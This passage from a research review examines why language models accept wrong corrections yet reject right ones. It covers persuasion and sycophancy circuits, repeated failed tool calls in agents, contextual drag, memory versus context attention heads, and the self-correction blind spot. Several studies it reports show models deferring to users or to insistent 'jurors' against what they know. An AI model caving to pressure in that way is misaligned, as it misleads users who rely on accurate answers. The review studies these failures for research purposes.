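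The model may also retain information about the right answer at other positions. Sun and colleagues trained probes on the option tokens and could distinguish the right option from the one the passage promoted. They then trained a small adjustment to the decision heads' keys, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points depending on the model. The adjustment could work only if the option tokens still carried information about which answer was right.

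Joswin and colleagues include a transcript in which Gemma answered a question about a patient with untreated diabetes. Gemma worked out the right urine values with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted those values. The model clearly still had access to the medical knowledge while reasoning, although in other transcripts the reasoning itself changed to fit the hint.

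Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a state down into many separate features, and describe the change as suppression. They took the features that the jury had altered and reset them to their usual values. Restoring the weakened features lowered the wrong answer's probability by 15.6 points, while removing the strengthened ones lowered it by only 2.3. But of those 15.6 points, just 1.8 went to the right answer, and most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. So the weakened features may have been only part of what supported the right answer.

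Steering away from an expert's influence is harder than this might suggest. For each question, Joswin and colleagues took the difference between the state with the physician's hint and the state without it. Adding that difference to the run without a hint changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted one. This is the same as copying in the whole hinted state, since

$$h_{\text{plain}} + (h_{\text{physician}} - h_{\text{plain}}) = h_{\text{physician}}$$

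The average difference across questions changed at most 7%. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the network has no general "trust this source" direction. A simpler explanation may be that the hints named different letters on different questions, so averaging largely cancelled whatever identified the letter. Averaging separately over hints for A, B, C and D would help decide between these explanations.

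### From accepted wrong corrections to refused right ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that the model could answer correctly and then got wrong because of someone else's claim. There appears to be no published patching study of cases where a model rejected a correct objection. Genadi and colleagues found many such cases but set them aside as outside their subject. When they questioned Gemma-3-4B's answers, 36% of all its answers were wrong and stayed wrong, which is about three quarters of its wrong answers.

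Models may accept right and wrong corrections through some of the same mechanisms. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a user is one case of the general process models use to revise their answers when they get new information. If so, weakening that process would make a model less responsive to good information too. Gupta and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments when they reduced attention to users' suggestions.

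Lee found the same problem with steering, as no steering vector reduced caving without also reducing self-correction. Lee also trained a probe only on conversations in which a model corrected a wrong answer, then tested whether it could predict when the model would abandon a right one. The probe improved on predictions from the model's initial confidence when the reply was cut short, but not when the model had room to finish its reasoning. The two kinds of change may therefore share an early tendency to switch, which later reasoning can override.

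Genadi and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They don't report how steering affected the repair of wrong answers, but their other figures imply it. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $a'$ the accuracy of the second, and $k$ the share of right answers abandoned, the share of wrong answers repaired is

$$c = \frac{a' - a(1-k)}{1-a}$$

Steering the attention heads in Gemma raised $c$ from about 24% to 39% and lowered $k$. In Llama, it lowered $c$ from about 25% to 22% and halved $k$. Both models resisted wrong pushback more often without losing much useful correction. The difference from Lee's result could come from the models, the questions or the choice of heads.

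Sun and colleagues' adjustment to the decision heads preserved more than 95% of the models' correct choices on prompts without persuasion. However, its training always rewarded the correct answer over the one in the passage, and the main tests don't show whether an adjusted model would still learn from a correct passage.

None of this shows what happens when a model rejects a valid correction. The closest evidence comes from cases where models resisted wrong claims. In Joswin and colleagues' experiments, probes could still find the right answer at the final position after the model resisted a hint. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the decision head's output stayed in the right option's cluster. Both results describe only the final stage of processing, so they don't show whether the wrong claim failed to register or registered and was later overridden.

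Cases where a model rejects a correct correction also differ from the cases in these studies. The model's first answer is wrong, so its knowledge may be missing or mistaken, whereas most of these studies selected questions that the model reliably answered correctly. Chen and colleagues also chose the wrong option that most strongly swayed the model on each question, and an ordinary correction may sway it less. Finally, a real conversation contains the model's first answer, which can make a change less likely, but most of the detailed circuit results come from single prompts with no earlier answer.

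The range of models and tasks is also narrow. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and had to answer immediately with an option letter. Chen and colleagues left out mathematics, but Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a single insistent user flipped the answers to 65.5% of calculation questions, compared with 44% in the humanities. The forced format can also exaggerate the effect. Four unanimous jurors flipped the answers to about 80% of the humanities questions when the prompt ended in "The correct answer is (", but 68% when it did not.

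Researchers could use the opinion heads to test why a model rejects a correction. Suppose Llama has answered (A) Saturn, the user has written "The answer is (B)", and the model repeats (A). An experimenter could replace the opinion heads' outputs with those from a run where a similarly worded correction to (B) succeeded. If the answer changes to (B), the correction probably did not register properly in the original run. If the opinion heads already pointed to (B) in that run and the retrieval heads still copied (A), the correction registered but a later step overrode it. The test would need both right and wrong proposals as controls, because heads that respond to whether an opinion is true could otherwise be mistaken for heads that carry the opinion. Chen and colleagues raise this concern about another study's heads, which are involved in both sycophancy and lying.

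If the user says only "That's wrong", the objection names no answer for the opinion heads to point to. The test would have to use the heads specific to pushback, and success would be harder to interpret because suppressing (A) only removes the rejected answer. The model could still choose Neptune.

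## How earlier answers and stored knowledge outweigh a correction

A correction can reach the position where the model forms its next answer and still not change that answer, because other components contribute more strongly to a different one. In the planet question, two influences compete with the user's "(B)". The model's own "(A)" is still in the conversation, where attention heads can copy it, and the model may have learned something in training that favours Saturn. Researchers have mostly studied these two influences separately.

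### The failed call as something to copy

When an agent's tool call fails, the software running the agent usually adds both the call and the error message to the context. *Feedback That Backfires* tests whether this record discourages the model from making the same call again. Its measure is the corrective gain,

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, e)$$

where $C$ is the context before the attempt, $a$ the failed call, $e$ the error message, and $\pi(a \mid \cdot)$ the probability that the model writes exactly that call next. A positive gain means that the record made the call less likely, and a negative gain means that it made a repeat more likely.

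The record could encourage a repeat just by putting the call's tokens where the model can copy them, whatever the error message conveys. To separate the two effects, the experiment also pairs the call with a neutral note $n$, such as "Call recorded.", which gives no verdict:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, n) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, e) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, n)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

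Suppose the log-probability of the failed call is −20 before the attempt, −5 after a neutral record and −4 after an error message. Copying raises the log-probability by 15 and the message's meaning raises it by 1, so the gain, measured as the drop from the starting value, is −16. Even if the error message worked well and lowered the log-probability from −5 to −9, the gain would still be −11.

The study tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office, with tools for files, contacts and calendars. It created the failed calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument, so every model was given the same failed calls. The gain was negative in all six models and averaged −17.4. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Copying accounted for 83% of the harm. The correct call also became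 more likely because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but its log-probability rose only about a quarter as much.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between models. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the smallest model would have repeated the exact failed call in 43% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B would never have repeated it.

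The paper argues that the models can read error messages but that copying has a stronger effect. A second task, repairing short Python programs, gives some support to this. The interpreter's output pushed the three models tested slightly away from the faulty program, though copying was far stronger. The office task gives weaker support. Only the smallest model was less likely to repeat a call after an error message than after a message reporting success. Three models were more likely to repeat it, and two showed no clear difference. Error messages often name the tool and the argument again, so copying may have cancelled out the effect of the reported failure. Some of these models may also never have represented the call as a failure.

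### Remedies for repeated calls

Rewriting the error message had little effect, as expected if copying causes most of the harm. Neither a shorter message nor a longer one that named the right argument measurably changed the log-probability of the model repeating the failed call. Quoting the failed call in the message raised that log-probability by 0.7, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.3. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect, much as telling a model not to use a word often fails.

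Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong lowered the log-probability by 13.2, which removed about three quarters of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so most of the benefit came from taking the call's text out of the context.

The paper then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding:

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
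|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed in the context | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description replaced the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| The software deleted all trace of the failure | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Call and error stayed, but the software blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| A description replaced the call and the software blocked repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

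Reducing repetition did not raise the success rate. In one run, the model tried to save a converted distance to a file and repeated the same faulty call five times. When exact repeats were blocked, it made the faulty call again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Instructing the model not to repeat did raise the success rate, though the paper does not establish why, and the instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

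Deleting the failure from the context was the worst option because the model then saw the same input as before and, under greedy decoding, made the same choice. Random sampling would introduce some variation.

In the free runs, agents repeated a failed call far less often when they saw the ordinary record of the failure than when they saw no record (31% compared with 80%). The earlier test used calls that the models would not have chosen themselves. Those calls started with a low probability and had plenty of room to rise, whereas a call that an agent has just made was already its preferred choice. The negative gain in that test therefore shows that copying is strong in small models, but not that an agent would do better if its software hid the failure.

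### Failed attempts in larger models

In each model family that *Feedback That Backfires* tested at more than one size, the larger model had the milder gain, mainly because copying weakened. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves this estimate to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and the paper rejects it as a forecast. The evidence for larger models is behavioural.

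Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation as the assistant's earlier replies and then asked the question again. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse with these mistakes in context, with losses of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Performance fell by at least another 14% when the number of repeated mistakes increased from one to five. The user never objected in these conversations, so the losses show the influence of an earlier answer but not whether a correction would overcome it.

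In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a correction. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. On difficult problems from the 2025 AIME competition, one failed solution lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5 and from 51.9% to 18.8% for the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

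In a further experiment, the models were told that the solution was wrong and warned not to copy its answer. Their accuracy was still well below what they reached without seeing the solution, except on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. The models' new trees were more similar to the failed solution's tree than trees they produced from scratch were. So a model can drop a rejected answer but keep much of the reasoning that led to it. Corrective gain would not capture this because it scores only exact repeats.

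When they had explicitly judged the draft incorrect themselves, the two Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. These comparisons are rough because each model noticed the fault on a different set of problems. Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after rejecting a draft. With one failed draft in context, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it became worse at using correct drafts.

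The evidence is therefore mixed on whether reasoning protects a model from its earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models working through a long task made more errors after seeing their earlier ones, and that larger models without extended reasoning were no better protected. However, Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled maintained stable accuracy even when all their earlier answers were wrong. This result may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the errors were of different kinds. An error from an earlier turn gives the model little to imitate in the current one, whereas a failed solution to the same problem gives it a complete line of reasoning to follow.

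### Self-anchored drift

A model can also commit to an answer before it has all the information. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems when it received them whole, 87.4% when one message contained all the pieces, and 65.9% when the pieces came in separate turns with its own replies in between. Most of the drop therefore came from the multi-turn format rather than from splitting the text. They call the cause self-anchored drift, in which guesses in the model's early replies pull the final answer away from what the user has since supplied.

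They used three measurements to look for this pull inside the network. One compares attention to the user's information with attention to the model's own earlier commitments,

$$\text{ratio}_\ell = \log \frac{\bar{A}_\ell(\text{user's information}) + \epsilon}{\bar{A}_\ell(\text{model's commitments}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{A}_\ell$ is the average attention from the answer's tokens in layer $\ell$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A higher value means that the answer draws more on the user's information, as far as attention weights can show.

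For the second measurement, the researchers masked the passages in which the model had committed to an answer and recorded how much the right answer's lead over the earlier wrong one changed. Masking helped mainly where the model was returning to its earlier wrong answer, as expected if those passages were making it keep that answer.

For the third, they replaced every earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and kept the user's messages unchanged. They then compared the model's predictions with those it made from the complete problem:

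$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, q_{\text{complete}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{neutral}} \,\|\, q_{\text{complete}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of predictions differs from another, so a positive $\Delta$ means that the real replies pushed the model further from its answer to the complete problem. With neutral replies, the predictions were closer to that answer. This comparison is better evidence than the attention ratio because it changes only the content of the earlier replies, not the number or length of the turns.

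A planted error had an even larger effect. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the researchers added a wrong solution in the assistant's role to a complete problem, and to 63.1% when they presented the same wrong answer as a hint from the user. The two insertions had different formats, so the gap doesn't show that the model gives more weight to text in its own role than to text in the user's.

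Lin and colleagues were able to remove most of this problem through training. They trained a copy of the model that answered from the conversation to bring its predictions closer to those of a frozen copy, which scored each next token as if it had been given the complete problem. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.5% in the split conversations and from 33.0% to 89.3% with the planted solution. The model could already solve these problems, so its earlier failures came largely from how it used the context.

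### Contextual inertia

In those conversations, new information arrived late, but nobody retracted anything. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, also studied users who start with some wrong conditions and then correct them. They define contextual inertia as a model's tendency to keep to its earlier reasoning after new instructions have made it invalid. In their opening example, a model recommends a ride-hailing service to a user in a hurry. When the user lowers the budget, the model keeps its old plan and suggests taking time to find a carpool, even though the user is in a hurry.

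To estimate how common this is, they collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, although the model usually solved the same problem when given all the information at once. GPT-4o then classified the cause of each failure. It attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies, which either contained errors that the model carried forward or made the later information misleading, and the rest to fresh mistakes in the last turn. GPT-4o judged this from transcripts, without a test of whether changing the earlier replies would change the final answer, so those replies might resemble the final error because both came from the same misunderstanding.

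In most conversations, the final answer closely resembled the previous reply, and correct answers resembled it about as much as incorrect ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models reuse their reasoning indiscriminately, but much reuse is appropriate. If a user changes one number in a word problem, a good second solution should look a lot like the first. Similarity alone doesn't show whether a model has updated the number or kept a step that the new number makes invalid.

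### Editing the wrong answer

A user can edit a model's wrong answer directly instead of adding a comment after it. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had an editor replace the faulty passage in a model's response and delete the later text that depended on it. The model then continued from the edited passage. In the planet question, the editor might correct Saturn's rotation period mid-explanation, delete everything after it, and let the model finish.

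They compared this with ordinary feedback on five benchmarks, using open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A version in between made the same edit but sent the edited response in a new user message, with all the earlier turns still in the context. The table gives accuracy for two of the smaller models by the end of the feedback rounds:

| Model and benchmark | Appended comment | Edited answer in a new message | In-place edit |
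|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-hard | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH-hard | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, GPQA | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On GPQA's science questions, most of the improvement came from writing the correction into the answer, even though the old wrong answers were still in the context. On the mathematics problems, most of the improvement came from removing the old answers and continuing directly from the edit. Old answers therefore explain only part of the difficulty. When a correction is appended as a comment, the model also has to work out which step it applies to and what that step should have been.

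The editor does that work in advance, so the comparison with ordinary feedback is uneven. In these experiments the editor was GPT-5-mini. When the researchers checked its work with Gemma on MATH-hard, only 40.6% of the edits were appropriate, so a careful human might do better.

In logic puzzles with a grid of cells, models that received feedback as appended comments kept more than 90% of the cells they already had right. But as the conversation lengthened, they adopted fewer of the corrections they received, and eventually fixed fewer than one in ten of the errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned. With in-place edits, models adopted more corrections and fixed more unmentioned errors in the later turns. When Choi and colleagues removed all but the latest response and comment, models kept fewer of their correct cells, but Gemma and Llama fixed more of the unmentioned errors. Copying from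 the history would explain both effects, though the researchers didn't examine the models' internals to test this.

Fifteen people with experience writing papers in English also used the method to revise summaries. They preferred it to ordinary comments on every measure, but liked having both options best. Most commercial interfaces don't let a model continue from edited text, which limits the method's use for now.

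A model keeps what it learned in training after an edit or a clean restart. If it learned the wrong answer, it can produce that answer again without copying it.

### Memory heads and context heads

To study stored knowledge, researchers usually give a model a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then ask which sport he plays. A model that answers "football" has relied on its training, while one that answers "basketball" has followed the prompt. Some attention heads in the later layers mostly raise the score of the learned answer, and others mostly raise the score of the answer in the prompt. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) calls these memory heads and context heads, terms taken from Jin and colleagues (2024).

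A head can do some of both, so they place each one on a scale,

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

where $c$ is the head's push towards the answer in the context and $m$ its push towards the learned answer. A pure context head scores 1 and a pure memory head −1. The heads have a causal role. Suppressing the top five context heads lowered the share of answers that followed the context by 83 percentage points in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 31 in Llama-3.2-3B. Suppressing the same number of random heads from the later layers changed almost nothing.

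In an earlier paper, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) suggested that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it answers from the context or from stored knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", then compared prompts that differed only in that instruction. Copying attention outputs from one prompt to the other in layers 12 to 16 switched the model between the two sources. The answer from the context appeared mainly after layer 24, so the middle layers seem to determine the source and the later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

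Next they searched for a direction $u$ of length 1 in layer 16 that carries the choice. The intervention removes whatever the state $h$ has along that direction and puts in a fixed amount $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + \lambda u$$

The model should follow the context when $\lambda = 6$ and its stored knowledge when $\lambda = -6$. With no instruction in the prompt, the intervention produced the right answer at both settings for 83% of the questions. The trained model got 95% with written instructions instead of the intervention. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the original instruct model, which had never trained on the task and did much worse with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

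The direction was found by training it to have a large effect, a method that can produce directions the model doesn't normally use. That is less likely here because the direction transferred to models that had not trained on the task, and because models whose states differed more along it under the two instructions performed the task better (a correlation of 0.91).

Turning this control towards the context would not be enough to make a model accept a correction. In a real exchange, the context contains both the user's "(B)" and the model's old "(A)", so doing this could strengthen either one. Minder and colleagues also found that the control worked best when the model could copy the answer directly, and "That's wrong" contains no answer to copy.

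### Changing roles and the effect of instruction tuning

Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). A head that promotes the context in one set of prompts may therefore promote memory in another, so adjusting it would not reliably make the model more or less open to correction.

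Steering experiments show that it is easier to make a model copy from its context than to make it ignore the context. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's internal states when the context was relevant to the question and when it wasn't. Adding a small multiple of this difference could make a model copy an answer from an irrelevant sentence, and this worked at several positions. Making a model ignore a relevant but false sentence took a multiple ten times as large and worked only at the tokens of the false answer, where it also made the model's text less fluent. Copying seems easy to trigger in these small models, which would help them adopt a correction that states the answer but would also make them more likely to repeat an earlier wrong answer.

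Instruction tuning can change how much a model relies on the prompt versus its stored knowledge. Pandere and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. When one short sentence in the prompt stated a false fact, the base models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in only 22% to 37%. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, and only two or three in each model family changed role, so tuning seems to have adjusted the heads' influence rather than built a new mechanism.

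That shift towards memory isn't general. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on six kinds of facts and found that the effect of later training depended on the model family. Compared with the base models, the average probability of the stored answer was 21 percentage points higher in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, 5 points lower in the Reasoning versions, and 13 points lower in Qwen3. The wording of the prompt could matter more than later training. For Qwen3-14B, changing a plain question into a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the probability of the stored answer by up to 95 points. A result from one prompt template is therefore weak evidence of how a model weighs corrections in general.

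### When a factual correction should win

A model is most likely to accept a factual correction when it has no firmly stored answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions about facts ranging from obscure to famous. When a contradicting sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these models answered first and then received the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Part of that drop could come from the introduction, which announced the conflict, as well as from the earlier answer.

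Once they had answered, all five models tended to follow a contradicting sentence less often when the fact was better known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the most obscure facts but only 53.8% of the best known ones. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, larger models also tended to keep more of their stored answers. Some of the apparent openness of small models comes from a lack of knowledge, since many of them couldn't name a book's author or a company's founder even without a conflicting statement. The link with how well known a fact is also has exceptions, and it disappeared in Qwen3-32B.

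Models are more likely to follow a claim in the prompt when it comes with supporting detail. When Pandere and colleagues put the same false fact in a longer passage with invented evidence, their tuned models followed it in 88% to 99% of cases, and the effect of instruction tuning almost vanished. Coherent passages also increased reliance on the context in all 31 of Fouilhé and colleagues' models. Instructions in the prompt can also determine which source a model uses. Jeripity Venkata found that models almost always followed a supplied document when asked to answer from it, but followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, when asked to use their own knowledge.

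In nearly all of these experiments, however, the statement in the context was false. A model that kept its stored answer was usually right, and the supporting detail that led it to change its answer was misleading. A true correction is different because it has to replace a stored answer that is wrong or out of date. Such an answer may be weakly stored and easy to replace, but a popular misconception may be stored as firmly as a famous fact.

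For the planet question, the results suggest that the user should give the two rotation periods along with "(B)". If the model still answers "(A)", the user could start a new conversation that includes the periods but leaves out the old answer. If the model answers "(A)" there too, that would suggest the cause is stored knowledge or weak reasoning, since there would be no earlier answer to copy.

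## How models process errors and critiques of their own

When no user or test reveals a mistake, a model has to notice it before it can correct it. Tao and colleagues' oracle-guided revision handled that step for the model, but other experiments leave it to the model and examine the network's internals. Most of them use arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to insert and score.

### Checking a sum by comparing digits

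In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check simple addition. Each prompt contained a short word problem, a worked solution and the start of a statement about whether the solution was valid. A correct solution might read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers put an error in either the sum ("5 + 8 = 16") or the final answer ("Jane has 16 apples") and left the other number correct. A model passed a pair of prompts if it accepted the correct solution and rejected the faulty one. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed about 60% of pairs, and its mathematics version passed 99%.

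To find the components responsible, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection between components rather than of each component. For each of eight sentence templates, they ranked the connections by their effect on the logit difference between "valid" and "invalid". They then kept the smallest set of top connections that reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's behaviour. Between 100 and 900 connections were enough, less than 0.1% of the total. Some of these mattered only for one wording, so the researchers scored each connection $e$ by the share of the eight circuits $C_i$ that contained it,

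$$f(e) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}[e \in C_i]$$

and dropped those below a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 53 connections appeared in all eight circuits for errors in the final answer, mostly in the middle layers at the position of that answer.

Some of the attention heads in these circuits are consistency heads, which compare the digits of the sum with the digits of the final answer without recomputing the sum. Qwen2.5 splits 13 into the tokens "1" and "3". When a solution that adds 5 and 8 has 13 in one place and 16 in the other, head 2 in layer 12 attends strongly between the two 1s but not between the 3 and the 6. When the numbers match, it attends strongly between both pairs of digits.

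A solution that repeats the same wrong number should therefore pass the check, and it usually does. With "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of pairs correctly, and the other models also did poorly. The researchers then copied the activations of six consistency heads from a prompt where only the sum was wrong into a prompt with the repeated error, which was enough to control the verdict. Because the patch supplied a mismatch that wasn't in the text, it shows that the verdict depends on these heads, not that the model had detected the wrong sum.

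All four models gave the right sum every time they had to complete the equation. But the connections that matter for computing the sum are mostly in the higher layers, and a linear probe could decode the right sum only there. The consistency heads operate in the lower and middle layers, before the sum is available.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They took the layer 22 state at the sum's first digit, where the model is about to predict the second digit, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions where only the sum was wrong did not drop markedly. The added state probably contained the predicted "3", which the lower layers could then use alongside the written "6". Writing the sum out again before giving a verdict should have a similar effect, because the new digits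 enter the network at the first layer.

These results come from small models that added two single-digit numbers and had to give a verdict immediately. The models were also checking solutions supplied in the prompt, not ones they had written.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in its own turn. In one version of a question, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model's turn already begins with "The answer is 3." In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's error but ends its own turn without correcting anything. The size of this self-correction blind spot is

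$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own, its blind spot $B$ is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 83% on trivial questions and 97% on school word problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

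These figures are mostly for planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, so the blind spot could account for a fairly small share of the mistakes models leave uncorrected in ordinary use.

The two versions differ in where the model's response begins as well as in who made the error. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new turn, but after an error in its own turn, it has to reverse itself partway through. Tsui can't separate these two differences and therefore attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship. Authorship may matter too, given how Gemma treated answers credited to another model in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

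Appending "Wait" to the wrong output reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 12% to 87% correct, slightly above its score with reasoning on (84%). "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is, so the models must have been able to find it themselves. It does suggest that something is wrong, much as "Are you sure?" does. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

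Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 markers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76% on mathematical tasks, although more than 98% of the examples weren't mathematical. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

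Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference between the two versions at the last token of the error gives a direction for conversational role:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

Subtracting a multiple of $d$ in layer 13 made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns, while a random direction of the same length generally had little effect. The direction came from word problems but also worked on the other tasks. At high strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user. "Wait" hardly moved the state along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

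### A formal account and its assumptions

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the blind spot mathematically. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes more tokens. If $h_t$ is the state at token $t$, the effect over $T$ tokens is

$$F_T = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

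The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. By standard linear algebra, applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes every disturbance fade if $\rho$ is below 1 and makes some disturbances grow if it is above 1. The paper's first main theorem states that a model has the blind spot exactly when $\rho \ge 1$.

The theorem assumes that each token's state is the previous token's state plus an update, but in standard transformers the residual stream accumulates across layers, not tokens. A chain of derivatives from each token to the next also leaves out attention's direct connections to earlier positions.

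Even with that assumption, the proof doesn't establish the link between a growing disturbance and a missed error. Its reasoning is that a model can't detect an error whose effect persists, but one could just as well argue that a model can detect an error only if the error leaves a lasting trace. The proof also treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance in its state, whereas Tsui inserted both as text.

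A second theorem covers words like "Wait". It defines a word's strength $\kappa$ as the relative size of the change it makes to the state, and says that the word triggers self-correction when

$$\kappa > \kappa^{*} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This threshold is positive only when $\rho$ is below 1, and in that case, according to the first theorem, there is no blind spot to remove. When $\rho$ is above 1, the threshold is negative and any word would pass. The algebra in the proof gives $\kappa < \kappa^{*}$, but the paper reverses the inequality with an informal argument about the worst case.

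The paper says the theorem accounts for the 89.3% reduction that Tsui measured. It gives "Wait" a strength of 0.243, compared with a threshold of 0.026. That threshold is for $\rho = 0.95$, but the paper's own estimates of $\rho$ are 1.31 and 1.22 for the two text models with a large blind spot. Exceeding a threshold also wouldn't predict the size of the reduction. The paper reports that its predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but that figure comes from a line fitted to the measurements, since the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists.

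The estimates separate these two models from two others trained with reinforcement learning, which had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and small blind spots. Tsui's explanation predicts the same split, but the fine-tuning experiment supports that explanation more directly than the estimates do.

### Hidden self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models can also recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors at the start of the reasoning that these models write before their final answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continues from this error, concludes that she sells 10 eggs and earns $20, and ends its reasoning. It then writes 3 + 4 = 7 in its final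 answer and gives the correct total of $18.

With planted errors, the three R1 models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gave a right final answer after wrong reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and in 41% to 59% on the harder MATH-500. They corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its reasoning much more often. Without planted errors, the models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases.

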